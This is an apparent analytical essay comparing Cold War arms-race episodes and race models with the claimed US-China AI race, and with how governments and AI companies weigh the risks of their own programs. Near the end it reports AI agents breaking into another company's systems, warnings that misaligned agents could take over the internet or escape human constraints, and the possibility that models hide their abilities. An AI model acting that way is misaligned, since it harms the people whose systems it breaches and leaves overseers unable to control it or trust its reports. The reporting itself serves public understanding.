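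In April 1962 Khrushchev talked of throwing "a hedgehog at Uncle Sam's pants" and noted that the Soviet Union would need a decade to catch up in long-range missiles. Some historians doubt, however, that the missile balance was his main motive for sending missiles to Cuba. In *The Cold War*, John Lewis Gaddis writes that historians long assumed Khrushchev acted because his bluff about Soviet missile strength had been exposed, but that this was not his principal reason. Gaddis gives more weight to Khrushchev's hopes for revolution in Latin America. Historians also disagree about whether he wanted leverage in Berlin, according to a review essay on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians.

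Air Force Magazine (2012) gives an explanation closer to deterrence. Khrushchev had watched Kennedy mishandle the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and thought Kennedy was weak. This is compatible with Naftali's account, because the American lead may have given Khrushchev a reason to send the missiles while his low opinion of Kennedy made the risk look acceptable.

It is harder to say how much the speech itself contributed. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, so he learned from the speech mainly that the Americans knew too and were willing to use the fact. He had announced the enormous Soviet bomb test of October 30 four days before Gilpatric spoke, though some accounts treat the test as his reply.

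### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their own program into the largest in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat.

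Many people in the Soviet program thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons program. American officials may have encouraged the mistake while the United States gave up its biological weapons. Garthoff has reported that American counterintelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret biological program.

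The false belief was probably only part of the reason. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and leading scientists promised new ones to win funding for molecular biology. Soviet leaders who did believe Nixon might also have welcomed being the only ones with such weapons. That would support the deterrence view, since American restraint would have given them an opportunity.

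The United States stopped its biological weapons program and the Soviet Union sped up its own, so restraint alone is not always enough to end a race. The Soviets had no good way to check that the American program had ended. Even an honest inspection might not have settled the matter, because vaccine research, which the convention allows, can look much like weapons research.

The expanded program also increased the risk to the Soviet Union from its own weapons work. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the leak as an example of a danger of developing a weapon, but misdates it to 1982.

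### Operation RYaN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"). The KGB told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs that NATO was preparing a first strike, such as lights on late in government ministries or unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that many officers did not believe in the threat but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow, he said, then took the reports as grounds for more alarm.

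Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. American ships and aircraft had been probing their borders, and in late 1983 NATO was about to put missiles in West Germany, the Pershing IIs, that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. NATO was responding to the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union had been aiming at Europe since the 1970s, so each side could truthfully cite the other's missiles as a reason to worry.

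In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO staffs held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

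Officials and historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. But in 1990 a presidential advisory board wrote that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since used records from the Soviet Union's allies to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was barely working at the time.

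Miles seems to have the better case about the exercise itself. Putting some aircraft on higher alert during a rival's nuclear drill is an ordinary precaution, much like SAC sending its crews to their bombers, and no known record shows Soviet leaders discussing an imminent attack that week. There is better evidence that the Soviets feared an attack more generally, since the KGB is unlikely to have set up RYaN otherwise. Perroots's restraint was sensible either way, because an American alert would have been the kind of sign RYaN was set up to detect.

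Ronald Reagan seems to have been surprised that the Soviets were afraid. A week after NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, he wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. He also went ahead with deploying the Pershing missiles, so the later improvement in relations doesn't show whether reassurance or firmness worked.

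### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of a race with shared danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the model would fit other technologies. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

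A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is better than letting an equally careful rival win by s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

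s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, five teams each choose a safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Two teams choose full safety.

The formulas change if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. These are the risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
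|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually don't either. But extra teams can make it safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, because a very capable and therefore careful team is more likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources toward speed.

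The risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two hostile teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and that the winner is the team with the higher score, which is capability minus safety. The weaker team would drop all its precautions to win, giving it a score of 1.2. The stronger team can then choose a safety level of at most 0.3 if it wants to win, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, it could choose full safety and still win. Teams that don't know how close they are have less reason to cut precautions.

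### When better information helps

This seems to contradict the history of mistaken sprints, in which better intelligence would have helped a lot, but the two cases involve different kinds of ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing and knows how many others there are, whereas the Americans of 1942 did not know whether Germany was racing at all.

Their formulas can estimate the danger of such a mistake. If a lone team with µ = 2 knows its own capability but wrongly believes it has one fully hostile rival, it will choose a safety level of half its capability, so the average risk of disaster is 50 percent. In a real race between two teams, the risk is lower, at 33 percent, because the more capable team wins and is also the more careful one. If the lone team learned the truth, it would have no reason to hurry and the risk would fall to zero.

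Perfect intelligence would raise the risk from 33 to 42 percent if the rival is real, and lower it from 50 percent to zero if the rival is imaginary. For a team that feels sure it has a rival, the intelligence reduces the risk on average if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the rival is imaginary.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. A small lead is then worth less, and closely matched rivals have less reason to cut corners. The race is then safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. In their main example, this reverses once a lead of 0.1 points gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

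They also point to South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs without setting off a race. This is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, because South Africa's neighbors could hardly have built bombs in response.

Believing that one is behind may be dangerous even if the belief is false. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a simulated race were more inclined to develop unsafely. Many did so even when they faced a large risk themselves. If officials behave similarly, the missile gap was dangerous partly because it convinced Americans they were losing.

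### Models in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

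If the danger is low, a company that holds back only loses ground, so both race. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer a stable outcome. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the security dilemma. In one example in this middle range, a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. Both would earn more if they slowed down together, but neither gains by slowing down first.

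Higher risk does not restrain companies in every model. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers companies that can stop for good but remain exposed to the danger they have already created. If a severe risk stays the same as the technology advances, they have no reason to stop, since stopping would not reduce it. They stop only if the risk grows fast enough with each advance.

The temptation to race also depends on how much better winning is than losing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium and racing, which is safe 85 percent of the time. On a scale where winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0, if the countries are equally capable and losing safely is worth 0.8, each can expect 0.9 from a joint moratorium. A country that broke it could expect at most 0.85, even if it were sure to win whenever disaster was avoided. If losing were as bad as a disaster,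 the moratorium would be worth only 0.5, and each country could be tempted to break it.

Restraint also depends on seeing what the other side is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies can hide new systems until they deploy them, a longer delay before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Better information makes the race safer here, because a company that can see its rival holding back has less reason to fear falling behind.

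## The claim of an AI race with China and the evidence for it

Americans who say that their country is in an AI race with China usually mean that China is close behind, that it is trying to build superhuman AI first, and that whoever gets there first will gain a lasting advantage. The case for a crash program depends on all three claims. If China is far behind, American developers have time to be careful. If China is close but isn't trying to be first, an American crash program may start a race. And an advantage that lasts a few months justifies much less risk than a permanent one.

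### Who says there is a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains the most ambitious official version of the claim. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. All 12 members voted for the report, which first recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies and a defense rating that would give the work national priority.

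One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Another, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be the "first mover". The commission was more cautious about how close China was, writing that the United States led in most of the things AI depends on, such as computing power and training data, but that China was advancing rapidly. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's description of the two countries as "neck and neck", but in the report the phrase refers to emerging technologies in general.

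The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". According to its opening lines, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Democrats have used similar language. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

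The White House and the commission mean different things by winning, though. The commission wants to invent something first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, as saying that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's, which is a contest for customers. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

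AI companies and their investors often bring up the race when they want something from the government. In 2017, according to the same article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its suggestions for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it thinks would help China.

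Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them.

The *Transformer* article draws on a study that its author wrote with the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article concedes that some people who tell the story believe it. The critics have some interest in the matter too, since *Transformer*'s main funder has long supported work on catastrophic risks. As with the Air Force's missile estimates, having an interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

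### How far behind Chinese models are

The quality of Chinese AI is fairly easy to check because the leading Chinese developers publish many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, publishes evaluations of these models because the AI Action Plan directed it to.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and two of the benchmarks used questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range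 of 4 to 14. The think tank CNAS puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site.

Other figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarizes, put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These figures are consistent with a gap of several months, because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index. That is only about 5 percent of the score of the American model GPT-5.2 Pro, which was about 152, but it amounted to four months of progress.

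A single good result can also mislead people. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third overall that month, but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). British and American government testers also found it far behind the best American models at hacking tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. That result is less certain than usual because CAISI, the American tester, based its estimate of the model's hacking ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

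The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, argued that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap roughly fits the usual six-month estimate. But a model this capable is now free to download, and anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove its safeguards. The danger comes mostly from criminals and spies who use the model, and it does not depend on China being first.

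Observers have misjudged China in both directions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through problems step by step before answering. China's DeepSeek matched the approach four months later with R1. The release surprised many people who had thought China was further behind, and it shook stock markets around the world. A few months later, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models before the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, China has never been less than four months behind.

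### Copied answers and scarce chips

Some of China's progress comes from American models. In distillation, a common technique, developers train one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than rediscovering everything. In September 2026 three American security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had already reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another company had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

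The accusers stand to gain from the charge, and it is hard to tell how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. But if the charge is right, a small gap is weak evidence that China could take the lead, because a company that learns from a rival model's answers can stay just behind but has much less to copy once it catches up.

China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated how much power its servers could use from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They concluded that Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about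 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of the range is only about 12 percent. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing one pair of data centers can't show how two countries compare, but estimates of total chip production also suggest that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory is one reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it can get at home, its output in 2028 would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

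Chinese developers are trying to manage with Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of them at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. Training on Huawei chips is harder, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that using them had delayed DeepSeek's next-generation model. Still, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

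Until recently, Chinese companies could also smuggle in Nvidia chips or rent them in data centers just outside China. In November 2026 the U.S. government and American AI companies moved to block both, along with distillation, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. If it does, the United States will have widened its lead without speeding up its own work. Advocates of a crash program should have to show that it would do better than such restrictions. The restrictions also have a drawback. Hart notes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they have a license to buy them, which gives Huawei more customers.

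### What China is trying to do

Little public evidence supported Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race to build it. Lovely argued only that the commission had failed to show that China was racing, not that it wasn't. The report also contained basic errors, such as calling OpenAI a model.

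The errors don't matter much, since commissioners can confuse a company with its product and still be right about China. The missing evidence is more serious, because the commission heard 59 expert witnesses that year and could have collected some. It also received classified briefings, so it may have had evidence that it could not print. But Helberg's claim was presented to the public as fact, without evidence that readers could check.

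China's published plans mostly set more modest goals than winning a race to superhuman AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Lovely notes that the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry suggests ordinary industrial growth. The more recent AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions "general artificial intelligence", but only as something whose development paths China will explore. *Transformer* adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI program would probably need.

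The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of government policy and partly because of the limits they face. Still, China plans to invest $532 billion in computing capacity over five years, or about $106 billion a year. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in one year, according to Stanford's index, though the two figures cover different things.

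Low spending on AGI is weaker evidence about intentions than it looks. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips might also talk mainly about efficiency and practical uses.

China's published plans could hide a secret one, and a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders want now. But an AGI program on the American scale would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide, as 500 Soviet missiles would have been.

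Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely with a stronger version of the same view, which Obsolete reprints. Gwern relied on Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had been meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race and were quietly confident of catching up within a few years of any American breakthrough. Gwern concluded that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project." This evidence is one traveler's impression, reported secondhand in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. China's behavior since then fits the description fairly well, except that it has trailed American advances by months rather than years.

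China is clearly competing for customers. The House committee reports that the Chinese government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with products that are hard to give up. By David Sacks's definition of winning, the two governments are in a race. This competition supports American efforts to offer better and cheaper products, but it is a poor reason to rush toward superhuman AI.

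Chinese officials also talk about the dangers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to the political system. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) could threaten human survival. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account said both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

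Such statements are some evidence against an all-out Chinese sprint, though not very strong. A country that is behind has a reason to favor a slower pace. American companies have also warned for years about the dangers of AI while building it as fast as they can.

### Whether being first would last

The AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. A country that comes second will have a similar system a little later, and both will keep improving.

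They also argue that AI methods spread too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but releasing the model showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 suggests that capabilities still spread about as fast.

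Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because rivals would need huge factories and years of practical experience to catch up. They contrast these technologies with AI, but AI runs on those chips. An American lead in computing power may therefore last much longer than a lead in any particular model, and RAND considers computing power the real American advantage.

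AI that improves AI might also make a lead last longer. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double its rate of progress. Over the next six months it makes twelve months' worth of progress at the old rate, while its rival makes six. By then the rival has reached the point where the leader's speed-up began. If the rival's progress now doubles too, it will stay six calendar months behind, but the gap in ability will be twice as large as before. Each further speed-up would widen the gap again, and a later slowdown would shrink it.

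Arbel and Tokson recognize this possibility but expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final limits. They suggest that China might do well under those limits. China has plenty of electricity but is very short of advanced chips, so a contest limited by hardware would probably favor the United States for at least several years. Their argument better supports the view that the lead might not grow without limit than the view that China would soon catch up.

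In the same reply to Lovely, Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead. If it built AGI a year before China, Chinese leaders would know that AGI was possible and would start a crash program. The United States could try to cripple that program, try to buy China off, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then face a rival with AGI. Gwern thought that people who wanted to race should have an answer before they started. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that to make a lead in a military race permanent, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation, and that trying any of these could lead to nuclear war.

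Even a temporary lead can be useful. If American models are five months ahead at finding flaws in software, companies have some time to repair the flaws before attackers get similar tools. A temporary lead is also enough for Aschenbrenner's idea of giving up part of a lead to work on safety. But these benefits are limited, and they justify much less risk at home than permanent control of the world's most powerful technology would.

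### How well the missile gap comparison fits

Lovely compares the alarm about Chinese AGI to the missile gap, and the two have much in common. Both times, the United States was ahead, some of the people raising the alarm had something to sell, and Americans assumed that a rival wanted what they would have wanted in its place. Kuiken, for example, argued from a general belief that everyone was heading toward AGI.

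Most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared during the missile gap did not exist, whereas China has dozens of capable AI models and trails the United States by about seven or eight months. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, so it is wrong to use the missile gap to suggest that Chinese AI is mostly imaginary.

Mistakes about Chinese AI are also much easier to correct than mistakes about Soviet missiles were. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, partly because hardly anyone could see the evidence. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in public rankings within about two months, and researchers can now buy satellite photographs that would once have been secret. But the tests cover only models that testers can get. They can't show what a company is holding back or what Chinese leaders want, and misjudged intentions caused much of the missile gap.

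People usually take the missile gap as a reason to distrust alarming estimates of a rival. Someone who applied that lesson to China at the end of 2024 would have been proved wrong by DeepSeek's R1 a few weeks later. Someone who then expected the worst because of R1 might have believed that China would catch up in 2025, which was also wrong.

The Soviet atomic bomb may be a closer parallel in one respect, since its design was largely stolen and Chinese developers have apparently learned a good deal from American models. When a rival can copy the leader's work, a crash program also speeds up the rival, so the leader takes on all the extra risk but gains only part of the extra lead.

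## How the risks of AI programs at home are weighed against losing to China

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given the clearest American statement of how to weigh these two risks. In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended. The memo doesn't define the word, and Pentagon officials also talk about alignment between offices, but the technical meaning seems more likely in an AI strategy.

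### Hegseth, Vance and Andreessen

Hegseth gave no probability for either risk and no estimate of the harm, so readers of the memo cannot tell how he reached his conclusion or what evidence would change it. He also told officials to approach tradeoffs between risks "as if we were at war", which, like the one percent doctrine, replaces a probability with an assumption.

He may still be right about much of what the memo covers. It is mostly about using commercial AI models, and one of its projects gives them to three million military and civilian staff. If a chatbot that drafts routine paperwork is slightly misaligned, the harm is small and waiting for a better one wastes time. But another project is for AI that helps manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and a misaligned system there could kill the wrong people or widen a war. The same answer is unlikely to be right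 for both projects.

Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects were moving, and wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He did not order a similar count of alignment failures. In a speech reported by Air University, he listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks". He may only have meant that tests should run faster. But the department needs tests to find out how well aligned a system is, so cutting them would hide the risk from its own AI programs without reducing it.

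President Trump later set a stricter standard. According to the think tank CFR, his memo on AI in national security requires military systems to be reliable, to keep working in unexpected conditions, and to follow the commander's intent. The government is therefore paying some attention to the risks of its own AI, but the standard's effect will depend on whether anyone can reject a system that fails it.

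Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He sounded less sure three months later, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His worry is reasonable, and unlike Hegseth he left the question open.

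The investor Marc Andreessen went further than either of them in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" and dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as "a profound category error". He complained, fairly, that people who feared such a disaster had no testable hypothesis, though his own prediction about China was not much easier to test.

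If China's defense ministry, rather than America's, had told its officers that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, American officials would probably have quoted this as proof that China was reckless.

### How Anthropic reported its own acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since a faster pace leaves less time for safety work. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

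In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

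METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, especially since METR later estimated the company's progress at about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The public version is a more serious problem because it presented a borderline result as "not yet". If American intelligence agencies had estimated that AI was speeding up a Chinese laboratory's research by a factor of 1.97, it is hard to imagine officials reassuring Congress that the factor had not yet reached 2.

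On November 9 Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it wrote in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. But the policy in force since July already counted expected progress, so Anthropic could have made a similar forecast in August.

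METR (2026) had also argued that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been correct, but a company that accepts weak evidence of its own safety may not notice when it is no longer safe.

METR had more access to Anthropic than most outside auditors get, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is respectable, because published research methods might help less careful companies. But it also means competition limits what the public can learn about the risk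 from Anthropic's own program.

Anthropic sometimes reports findings that count against it. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways its reasoning could be wrong. For example, models may be better at hiding their abilities than the company believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is not fully independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

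### Public warnings and a delay in training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened at their own company. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was as badly misaligned might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Company leaders who publicly warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe are not simply judging rivals more harshly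 than themselves.

Their warnings may also serve their interests. Calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful, and an industry-wide slowdown might suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger a good deal in its October filing for its stock market debut. In his reading, Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals unless AI took over more of its research, and would not slow down alone.

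A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little, and it did so alone. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

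The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's view that Anthropic has taken a step in the right direction but not gone far enough.

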